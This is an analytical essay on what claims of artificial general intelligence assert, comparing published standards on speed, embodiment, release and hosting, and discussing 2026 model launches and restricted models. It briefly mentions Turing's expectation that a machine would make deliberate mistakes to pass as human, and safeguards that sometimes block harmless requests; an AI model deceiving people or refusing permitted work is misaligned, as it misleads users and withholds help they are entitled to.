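# Criteria for artificial general intelligence: speed, embodiment, access and hosting

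## What a claim of general intelligence asserts, and four conditions attached to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth and level of ability of a human being. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* People still disagree about how much a system must be able to do to count as AGI. They also disagree about whether it must answer at human speed, have a body and be available to the public, and whether it may depend on computers in a distant data centre.

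### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that AGI was no longer a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, as it had once been, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this remark as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman said that the model to cross most people's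 threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra, or the next.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, was less guarded. He posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a commentary by the consultancy Forrester. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, connects the post to Astra's launch. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents.

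The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal on the subject, responded on 10 September with a review of the evidence. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) begins by noting that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. The reviewers therefore gathered tests that researchers have proposed over the years and looked for Astra's results on each. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, as well as tests of coffee-making, employment, video games, autonomous driving and laboratory science. Astra had strong results on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had tested it directly on others. The reviewers' main finding was that the field has no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so neither Brockman and Huang nor their critics can cite an agreed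 standard that Astra has met or failed.

In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised an objection that is probably more useful. OpenAI has sometimes described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and Johnson asked which humans, smarter at what, with which tools and memory, and "Under what conditions?" She does not believe Astra is AGI, because she sees no definition or measure stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, that is a reason to withhold judgement, since it undermines a confident "no" as much as a confident "yes".

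Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, wrote on the day of the launch that Astra looked like a genuine advance. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) denied that success on a benchmark proved AGI and expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. A few days later, he said Huang's post came with "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of these tasks describe something closer to superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond the human, and that critics who ask for so much are unfairly raising the standard.

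### Breadth and level

Forrester's verdict is more or less that AGI has arrived but is barely competent. Both can be true because a system's breadth, the range of different things it can do, is distinct from its level, how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models (networks trained to predict the next word of a text) could write about almost any subject, but poorly. Musser draws this contrast in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article that also shows how much informed people disagree when they weigh breadth and level differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came with those early language models, since they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, thinks it has not come yet, because a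 truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, has been using Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind turned the separation into a grid, with levels from "No AI" to "Superhuman" along one side and a division between narrow and general systems along the other. They classed the ChatGPT of that time as a general system at the lowest level above "No AI". Two people can therefore agree about everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, if one requires modest ability across a broad range of tasks and the other requires expert ability across the whole range.

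Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. Different problems call for different abilities, and strength in one can come with weakness in another. Small children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. If Gopnik is right, a claim of general intelligence can only be shorthand for a long list of separate abilities, and somebody has to choose the list. That person must still decide which conditions to hold fixed, because a system exercises each ability at some speed, by some physical means and with some equipment.

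### What the claim is about

An ability is something a system can reliably do. It is easy to confuse with a performance, which is something the system did on one occasion, and with availability, which is about who gets to use the system. A student who speaks Portuguese has the ability even while asleep. Her oral examination is a performance. She may do badly because of nerves, and a classmate who barely speaks the language may do well by memorising a dialogue. Whether the student takes on translation work is a matter of availability.

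Performance is weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a person. Mitchell objects that when an AI system does well on the bar exam or a school entrance test, the mark alone does not show whether it came from flexible understanding or from repeating training data. Examiners can infer a good deal about what else a person can do from the same mark, but that inference may fail for a machine. Marcus was addressing this problem when he called the robustness of Astra's skills the key question, as was Johnson when she said that a high benchmark score establishes strong performance on that benchmark.

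Availability is easier to separate from ability. Brockman recalled in the Stratechery interview that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, finished training in about August 2022. OpenAI released it the following March. In the months between, the model could already give sensible answers to most questions staff asked it. Unless later work changed the model, the public launch let more people use it without changing its ability to answer questions.

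There is also some looseness in the word "it". A model is the trained network itself. Around the model sits a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The model together with the harness, tools and memory it works with makes up a system, and deployment means putting a system into real use outside the laboratory. These differences can be large in practice. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, and in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* the testers describe running Astra in two harnesses. One let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and with that change Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. (The foundation added that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.)

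Brockman regards such arrangements as details. It does not matter to him whether a memory sits inside the network or on a scratchpad, provided that the whole thing learns and adapts as a real AI should. This position is defensible, but it means that the claim to general intelligence is about a system, and whoever makes the claim has to say which one. Results from different systems also have to be kept separate. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reviewers pointed out that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, while Astra had formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore evidence about what OpenAI can build, and only the formalising and verification are evidence about Astra.

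### Four conditions

Latency is the time between an input and the response to it. A translator who takes days to return a contract may know a language as well as a courtroom interpreter does, but a witness needs someone who can respond within seconds. Latency also differs from throughput, the amount of work done per unit of time. The translator might finish more pages in a week than anyone else and still keep each client waiting for days. A person who makes latency a condition of AGI requires the system to respond within some time limit, usually one based on how quickly humans respond.

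Embodiment means having or controlling a physical body with sensors and some means of movement. Someone who talks a friend through changing a tyre over the telephone has the knowledge but relies on the friend to do the physical work. Older ideas of machine intelligence often assumed that machines would be able to do such work themselves. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car, and the coffee test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. By Mitchell's account, common definitions of AGI dropped physical ability when it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. This change made the definitions easier for machines to meet.

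An access restriction limits who may use a system or what it will do for them. A pharmacist, for example, can hand over morphine but won't without a prescription. Astra was released with both kinds of restriction. Fried reported that OpenAI first gave it to a limited set of organisations, promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days, and kept its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Anyone who thinks AGI must be open to users would have to say which of those release dates matters and whether the withheld capabilities count.

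Remote hosting means running a system in a data centre that users or robots reach over a network. A map application that fetches its directions from a server can fail in a tunnel, where a paper map would still work. Some people hold that a system should count as AGI only if it can run locally, without relying on a remote server.

These conditions tend to occur together. A household robot whose model runs in a data centre has a body, depends on a network, and loses a little time whenever the robot and the model exchange data. If it drops a cup, an observer could not tell from the broken cup alone whether the cause was the model's judgement, the gripper or the connection.

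### Defining, testing and practical conditions

A condition can bear on a claim of general intelligence in three ways. A defining condition is one that a system must meet to be generally intelligent. A testing condition must be met for others to find out whether the system is generally intelligent. A practical condition affects how useful the system is, or how much it changes the world, but not its intelligence. Much of the quarrelling over AGI is between people who agree that a condition matters but have not noticed that they disagree about which kind of condition it is.

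If a surgeon who has done two thousand operations in Lyon moves to a country that does not recognise her licence, she may not operate there. The patients on the waiting list get no benefit from her, but she is as skilled as she was in Lyon. The licence is a practical condition that affects whether she can use her skill.

A surgeon who has worked alone for twenty years in a remote clinic, with no colleagues watching and no records, may be superb, but a hospital thinking of hiring him has no way to know and would be foolish to take his word for it. Observation is a testing condition here, because its absence limits what the hospital is entitled to believe. Nobody can tell yet whether he is good, which is different from concluding that he isn't. Marcus's complaint that enthusiasts had an advance look at Astra and sceptics did not rests on the same point. Restricted access does not make a model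 less capable, but it does make its maker's account harder to check. Fixing this doesn't require public release, since a few competent observers would be enough, as they would be in the surgeon's operating theatre.

A third surgeon is in Nairobi, while the patient is in Aberdeen. Distance is a practical condition, and a serious one for the patient. Suppose the hospital installs a robotic arm so that she can operate over a network, but the connection lags so badly that she misplaces her stitches. The failure shows that she cannot do the operation over that connection. It shows very little about her own ability, so the hospital would be wrong to record her as unskilled.

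Unlike these three cases, surgery has defining conditions. A surgeon who needed an hour for each stitch while the patient bled would not be skilled, because working within the time a patient's body allows is part of the skill. Using one's hands is part of it too. Yet a surgeon who loses the use of her hands keeps nearly everything people mean by her intelligence, including the ability to tell a junior colleague where to cut. The same condition can define one ability and be incidental to another, so showing that speed or a body is essential to a particular job does not by itself show that general intelligence requires it.

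## What the published standards say about speed, bodies, release and hosting

Researchers and companies have written standards for machine intelligence since 1950, for different purposes. Some wanted to know whether a machine could think. Others were forecasting an arms race or an economic boom, or needed a rule for settling a prediction. None of the main standards sets rules for all four of speed, embodiment, release and hosting, and most leave out at least two.

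### Turing's typed conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposes replacing the question "Can machines think?" with one that people could answer. He starts from a game for three people. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room, knows them only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. The players type their answers so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. Ideally a teleprinter, a device that sends typed text along a wire, connects the rooms, though a go-between could relay the messages instead.

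Turing deliberately kept bodies out of the imitation game. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, so the interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players. They may boast about their strength or looks, but the interrogator cannot ask for a demonstration. The game therefore doesn't penalise a machine for being ugly or a man for being slower than an aeroplane.

Turing set no time limit for an answer. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the reply, 105621, comes after about thirty seconds. (The correct sum is 105721.) The answer to a simple chess problem takes fifteen seconds. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to answer as a person naturally would, so a slow, wrong sum helps the machine, and it can lose the game by answering too quickly. He noted that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself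 away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and he expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes.

The machine could also lose by answering too slowly. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. A machine that needed an hour for each reply could not answer a single question in that time. But the five minutes are part of his prediction, not a rule of the game, and he treated speed as something engineers could supply. Parts of the computers of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he thought left a comfortable margin.

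Turing did not discuss public release. He asked whether any imaginable computer would do well in his test, whether or not anyone had built it. He also did not say where the computer should run, but in his preferred set-up a wire connects it to a judge elsewhere, so the test does not support the view that real intelligence has to run on the spot.

### A definition for an arms race

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", trace the term to Mark Gubrud. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) about how self-replicating factories and advanced AI might destabilise relations between armed states. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in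 essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

Speed belongs in this definition because Gubrud was worried about an arms race in which factories copy themselves. A country that starts one copying cycle late would have roughly half its rival's forces, so even a brilliant planner would be of little use if it took a month to reply.

Gubrud does not require the system to have a body. In his examples, which range from organising a mine or a factory to piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle, the machine replaces the human brain but not the drills or the aircraft. The system must be able to operate that equipment. It must also be usable, but this does not require public release, since an army could use it in complete secrecy.

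Morris and colleagues criticise Gubrud's definition for stressing brain-like processes as well as abilities. That criticism is fair for the word "complexity", but Gubrud immediately added that such systems need not follow the brain's design or be conscious. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition without the words "industrial or military". The shortened version reads like a description of general usefulness, so a reader could easily miss why Gubrud included speed.

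### Valuable work and cognitive tasks

OpenAI's 2018 Charter reserves the term AGI for systems that are highly autonomous and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It gives no figure for speed, so a machine that did better work than people but took much longer could strictly meet the definition. Anyone applying the definition to actual jobs would soon need a time limit, though, because employers pay for work by a deadline.

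The Charter is just as unclear about whether AGI needs a body. It does not specify whether "most" valuable work is measured by hours, wages or occupations, and a system that cannot lift a box might qualify on one measure but not another. Morris and colleagues infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that the company did not mean to include robotics. This is weak evidence, since a company can drop a research programme without revisiting a definition it wrote three years earlier.

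The Charter is more informative about release. OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI for everyone's benefit, and to stop competing with a safety-minded project that comes close to building AGI first. Both promises assume that a developer can have AGI before deciding what to do with it. OpenAI's chief executive makes the same assumption in a more recent statement of the company's aims, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", which implies that AI can be general before people have access to it. However, Morris and colleagues think that a definition based on economic value tends to make deployment a requirement, because a system has to be in use before it produces any.

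According to Morris and colleagues, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, described AGI as a machine that can "do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do", without mentioning work or economic value. Legg has more recently called this level "minimal AGI", to distinguish it from a full AGI that could also match the most exceptional human achievements. His definition covers only cognitive tasks, so it doesn't require a body. It also sets no conditions on response time, release or the location of the computer, and Morris and colleagues add that it doesn't specify which tasks or which people.

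Legg is also one of the authors of the "Levels of AGI" paper, which examines nine existing definitions and draws six principles from them:

- judge what a system can do and not how it does it;
- consider breadth and level together;
- count cognitive tasks, and metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but do not require physical ones;
- judge potential and not deployment;
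- test with tasks that people value in real life;
- describe a path with several levels instead of one finishing line.

Morris and colleagues directly address two of the four conditions, embodiment and deployment. They think physical ability makes a system more general but is not required for AGI, though they allow that some routes to AGI may turn out to need a body. They also reject deployment as a requirement, because legal and social obstacles could then keep a system from counting as AGI even if it had the necessary abilities.

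Morris and colleagues give no rule on speed or hosting. Their levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill: a "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A percentile could reflect speed if the examiner timed the task, but they do not say whether the examiner should. The principle about valued tasks is also hard to reconcile with the one about physical tasks. Many tasks people value must be done by hand or are worthless if finished late, so whoever picks the tasks can make physical ability and speed requirements without saying so.

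### Disagreement over speed

The more recent standards differ most over speed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives it the largest role. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says he dislikes the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI" instead. He wants a threshold from which to forecast the next five to ten years.

The definition, which Amodei repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It has every interface a remote worker has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access, and it can work alone on tasks lasting weeks. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies can run at once, each absorbing information and acting at "roughly 10–100x human speed". Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses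 in a datacenter".

Amodei treats his figure for speed as rough. In the second essay he imagines AI systems working hundreds of times faster than people, but in the same sentence he gives his imagined country of AI systems ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. These figures look like inputs to a forecast, and he would be unlikely to reject a system that met every other criterion at eight times human speed. He also expects the rest of the world to slow such a system down, since biologists may have to wait days or weeks for a cell culture however quickly the experiment is designed.

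Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, treat speed as part of the mind. For them a system is AGI if its "cognitive versatility and proficiency" are at least those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The list has ten domains, each worth 10% of a total score:

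- general knowledge of the world
- reading and writing
- mathematical ability
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory, which holds information while it is in use
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed, meaning the ability to do simple cognitive tasks quickly

Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100% as AGI. A system with no points for speed and full marks on everything else would get 90% and fall short, so speed is a defining condition. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 a total of 57%, but both models got 3 out of 10 points for speed.

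They leave out motor skills and touch because they want to score the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They describe their subject as human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and warn that the score does not directly predict automation. They do not discuss release or hosting. They say that anyone can check by hand whether an AI solves the tasks, but only people with access to the system can do this.

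Gary Marcus co-wrote the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. According to Morris and colleagues, he also proposed five tasks for judging AGI in 2022, one of which was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. A system that can't control a robot would fail that task but could still score 100% on the Hendrycks test. One person can reasonably support both tests, but a developer whose system passed only one would be tempted to quote that one.

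Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also divide intelligence into ten parts. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, then plot where each system falls in the human range on each faculty.

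Speed is not on this list. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, since a person with a better strategy solves a problem sooner, but it also depends on the hardware and the network. They would therefore measure response speed throughout without treating it as a faculty. They are clear that speed matters in use, since a self-driving car has to spot a hazard quickly, and a system that fixes a programming error in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They thus treat speed as a practical condition, while Hendrycks and colleagues make it part of the definition, although both groups started from the psychology of human intelligence.

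Burnell and colleagues include motor control, meaning control of a body or robotic actuators, among the abilities they expect of a generally intelligent system. Read literally, this goes further than the "Levels of AGI" paper, which shares three authors with theirs. But motor control is only one of the abilities they list under generating outputs, alongside writing, speech and computer use, and they leave open how testers should combine the scores within a faculty. A system without motor control might therefore still score above the human median. They also leave touch and smell out of the detailed list for now, because nobody knows how much these senses matter to intelligent behaviour.

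ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This does not require speed. ARC Prize measures efficiency on ARC-AGI-3, its set of unfamiliar games, by counting actions. The games are turn-based, so thinking longer before a move does not add to the count. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The definition could also cover physical skills such as juggling, but the test consists of abstract games on a screen.

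### Announcements and profits

Release hardly appears in the standards that researchers have written for measuring ability. It does appear when somebody has to settle a forecast. The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question on when developers will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system has to:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that allows images and audio as well as text;
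- assemble a complicated model car from ordinary instructions, once someone has fitted it with suitable actuators;
- reach set scores on tests of general knowledge and programming.

This is the only standard here with an outright robotics requirement. Even so, the system need not come with a body of its own.

Requiring a public announcement is much weaker than requiring public release. Under the rules, a direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developers can settle the question, so a company could satisfy them without ever selling the system. A system kept secret would not count until the news came out. This is a strict form of testing condition, because forecasters cannot score a prediction about an event that nobody has reported. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, which replaces the model car requirement with learning an old Atari game within the equivalent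 of 100 hours of real-time play. That limits how much the system may practice, but a slow system could stay within the limit if the game waited between moves.

Definitions based on economic results are tied more closely to release. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing by a group that evaluates AI systems, mentions definitions that depend on generating $100 billion in profits or raising world economic growth to 10% a year. A company might conceivably earn the profits by using its system in secret, but that much world growth would require very many people to use AI. METR itself reserves the term for AI that automates nearly all non-physical work to an expert's standard, even projects that take months. "Automates" is ambiguous in the same way as the Charter's "outperform", because it could mean that the AI is able to do the work or that employers are already using it to do so.

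### The standards side by side

In the table, "no mention" means that the authors give no rule on the point, not that they considered the condition and rejected it.

| Standard | Speed | Body | Release | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing (1950) | No time limit; sample answers take 15 and 30 seconds | No requirement; the interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the machine | No mention | No rule; ideally a wire links machine and interrogator |
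| Gubrud (1997) | Must rival or surpass the human brain | No body needed, but must be usable in industrial and military operations | No mention | No mention |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | No mention | No mention | Assumes AGI can exist before deployment | No mention |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | No mention | No requirement | No requirement | No mention |
| Legg's "minimal AGI" | No mention | No requirement; cognitive tasks only | No mention | No mention |
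| Amodei (2024) | Roughly 10–100 times human speed | No body, but must control equipment through a computer | No mention | Pictures a data centre |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | One of ten domains, worth 10% | No requirement; leaves out motor skills and touch | No mention | No mention |
| ARC Prize (2026) | Counts actions, not seconds | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Measure it, but not as a faculty | Motor control is one ability among many | Separate tests for deployment | No rule; network speed is a non-cognitive influence |
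| Metaculus | No limit on response time | Must assemble a model car, given actuators | Public announcement, not public use | No mention |

### Measuring minds and predicting effects

Much of the variation comes from the standards' different purposes. Someone measuring a mind tries to remove every other influence on the result. Turing removed looks and voices, Hendrycks and colleagues removed motors and sensors, and Burnell and colleagues left speed off their list of faculties partly because a poor network can slow down a good reasoner.

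A forecaster, by contrast, has to allow for both the time a machine spends thinking and the time it spends waiting for data, because an hour of idleness in an automated factory causes the same loss either way. Gubrud and Amodei therefore specify how fast the system works and which equipment it can operate, and Amodei adds how many copies can run. Neither asks for a body, since an army or a laboratory already owns machines that a clever enough system could control.

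The pattern has exceptions. Hendrycks and colleagues measure cognitive ability but still include speed, because the human tests they follow include it. The Charter concerns economic work but doesn't explicitly mention speed. Metaculus is a forecasting site, but its model-car test doesn't predict any particular economic effect. The question presumably includes the test because no chatbot could pass it by talking.

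Hosting fits neither purpose very well, and no standard in the table requires a system to run locally. Amodei comes closest to taking a position, and he describes AI systems that run in a data centre. There may be good reasons to deny that a system is AGI because it depends on a remote server, but none of these standards supports doing so.

Suppose a company had a system that reasoned as well as any educated adult but took a week to write each reply. Burnell and colleagues could place it above the human median on every faculty and record its slowness separately. Hendrycks and colleagues could give it 90% at most. It would not fit what Gubrud or Amodei describes.

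## Whether restricted or unreleased systems can count

Morris and colleagues argue that a system need not be deployed to count as AGI, a position they call "Potential, not Deployment". If they are right, a company could have AGI that nobody outside the company has tried.

### The argument against requiring deployment

The argument has three premises:

1. To call a system AGI is to classify it by what it can do.
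2. Whether anybody deploys the system depends partly on other things, such as law, social acceptance, ethics and safety.
3. Something that makes no difference to what a system can do should make no difference to how people classify it.

Deployment therefore cannot be a requirement for AGI. Morris and colleagues state the first two premises but not the third, which their argument also needs. Without it, someone could agree that only a regulator is preventing a system's deployment and still insist that the system is not yet AGI.

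The second premise is hard to dispute. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Anthropic has had to pull earlier versions of its Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models because of government directives. If the definition of general intelligence required deployment, a system could stop qualifying when officials issued such an order and qualify again when they lifted it.

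People who disagree with the conclusion usually understand the first premise differently. Morris and colleagues give the example of labour. One definition might require that a system has replaced a certain amount of human labour, which is a fact about the economy, while another might require only that it is capable of doing so, which is a fact about the machine. A forecaster can use "AGI" for the economic event, but then a strike or a licensing law could postpone AGI even if the software stayed the same. Few people who argue about whether Astra is AGI seem to use the term that way.

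Under this argument, deployment can still count as evidence. Companies also hold products back because the products don't work. If a firm had claimed for three years to have a general system but hadn't released it, despite waiting customers and no legal barrier, outsiders could reasonably suspect that the system was less capable than claimed. That would be a reason to doubt the firm's demonstration, but a good demonstration could remove the doubt.

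The word "potential" is slightly misleading here, because it can suggest an ability the system might develop later. Morris and colleagues mean something closer to an existing ability that has not been deployed. They ask for a demonstration that the system can do the tasks, so a model that would pass after another month of training has not yet met the requirement.

### Realistic tests without a release

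Morris and colleagues also want tests to have ecological validity, meaning that tasks should resemble those people value in real life. They say that benchmarks should approximate "deployed rather than idealized performance", which seems awkward to combine with their view that deployment should not be a requirement.

Their example is DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. They estimate that it is an "Expert" system at its one task, since it makes better pictures than most people can draw. But most users could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures, and skilled prompt writers even sold theirs on an online marketplace. In practice the system may therefore only be "Competent", which a developer who looked only at the best pictures would miss.

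Developers can usually test a system realistically without releasing it. For example, a developer can invite two hundred ordinary people to try an unreleased image generator on jobs from their own work, and count how many get a picture they can use. Morris and colleagues similarly lean towards including dangerous abilities, such as advanced biochemistry, in tests of AGI, provided that examiners run the tests in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. They worry, however, that a public version of such a test would give malicious people something to train for.

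Some work is harder to test in a laboratory. A system might win its first fifty negotiations and then do worse once the other side has learned its habits. Volunteers in a laboratory trial may not care enough about the outcome to learn those habits. Evidence about such tasks has to come from something close to real use, so a developer who has kept a system in the laboratory should claim less about how well it does them. A limited trial with real suppliers and real money would provide most of this evidence, so the developer does not need a public launch even for these tasks.

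DALL-E 2 also shows that a rating can depend on the user's skill. It was "Expert" with a skilled prompter and "Competent" with an ordinary user. Both ratings are valid, but a developer who publishes only one should say which kind of user it describes.

### Profit as a criterion

Criteria based on economic results give deployment a larger role. The best-known one comes from an undisclosed 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which The Information reported on in December 2024. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. The companies would regard AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

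Read literally, this defines AGI by potential, because OpenAI's systems had to be able to make the money but need not have made it already. But nobody can demonstrate in a laboratory that a system is able to earn $100 billion, because profit depends on what customers will pay, what electricity costs and what competitors charge. If a rival gave away an equally good system, OpenAI's system could lose its ability to generate the profits without itself changing, which the third premise rules out. The criterion is also too easy in one respect, because a company could conceivably make $100 billion from a very good search engine or a program that designs weight-loss drugs, neither of which would need any breadth.

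A smaller economic test avoids some of these problems. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the task's length and realism but warn that a system told to pursue only profit may do harm. The system would need a bank account and permission to trade, but it would not have to be released publicly. Luck is a more serious problem. If a hundred companies each let a system stake its money on one long shot, a few would probably succeed and the public would hear mostly about those, so examiners would have to repeat the test many times with the same system.

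Morris and colleagues add that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no well-defined price. Book sales or a chief executive's success may reflect them indirectly, but it is unclear whether economic value captures all of them. Earnings are therefore good evidence that people find a system useful, but rather poor evidence of how many different things it can do.

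### A model that outsiders cannot use

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased internal model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the papers fall into 372 families of results, that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the same model produced the Navier–Stokes proof in September. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

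It would be strange to deny that the model is good at mathematics just because the public cannot use it. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, as saying that a human who achieved the model's result on the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in the subject for younger mathematicians.

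An internal version of Astra was also doing research mathematics before Astra's release, just as GPT-4 was answering staff's questions before it was released. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, about a month before Astra's launch, presents ten results that the internal version had found.

None of this makes the October model AGI. The manuscripts are evidence of one ability, and a generally intelligent system needs many.

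### The same model with and without safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos "are the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it to all users. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

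Most people cannot use Mythos, but approved users outside the company can. An approved laboratory, for example, can see how the model handles a hard biology question and could tell others what it found.

Fable is restricted in what it will do. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, an earlier version, in June, it explained that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead if a user asks about certain sensitive topics. Anthropic had set the safeguards cautiously and admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

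In August Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. The company reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Somebody who asked about a puzzling blood test before and after the update might have got a noticeably better answer afterward, even though Fable 5 had not learned any biology in between, because Anthropic had been withholding an ability the model already had.

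This arrangement could easily mislead an examiner. Anyone who gave Fable 5 a biology exam in June may have been grading Opus 4.8's answers to some of the questions. The total score would accurately measure what the public could get from Fable 5, but not what the underlying model could do. To measure the underlying model, the examiner would need access to Mythos, or at least a record of which model answered each question.

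A claim of AGI is about a whole system, including its safeguards, so a critic could say that Mythos and Fable are two systems and that only Mythos has the full range of abilities. This is consistent, but it makes little difference to whether Fable is general. Morris and colleagues say that showing that a system is not AGI requires finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot adequately perform. People cannot typically break into a secure network or engineer a virus, so being unable to do these things would not show that Fable is not AGI.

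Refusals would matter more if a system declined nearly every request. An outsider could not tell such a system from one that knew nothing, so the maker's claims would be the only evidence of its intelligence.

### Ability that a developer trained away

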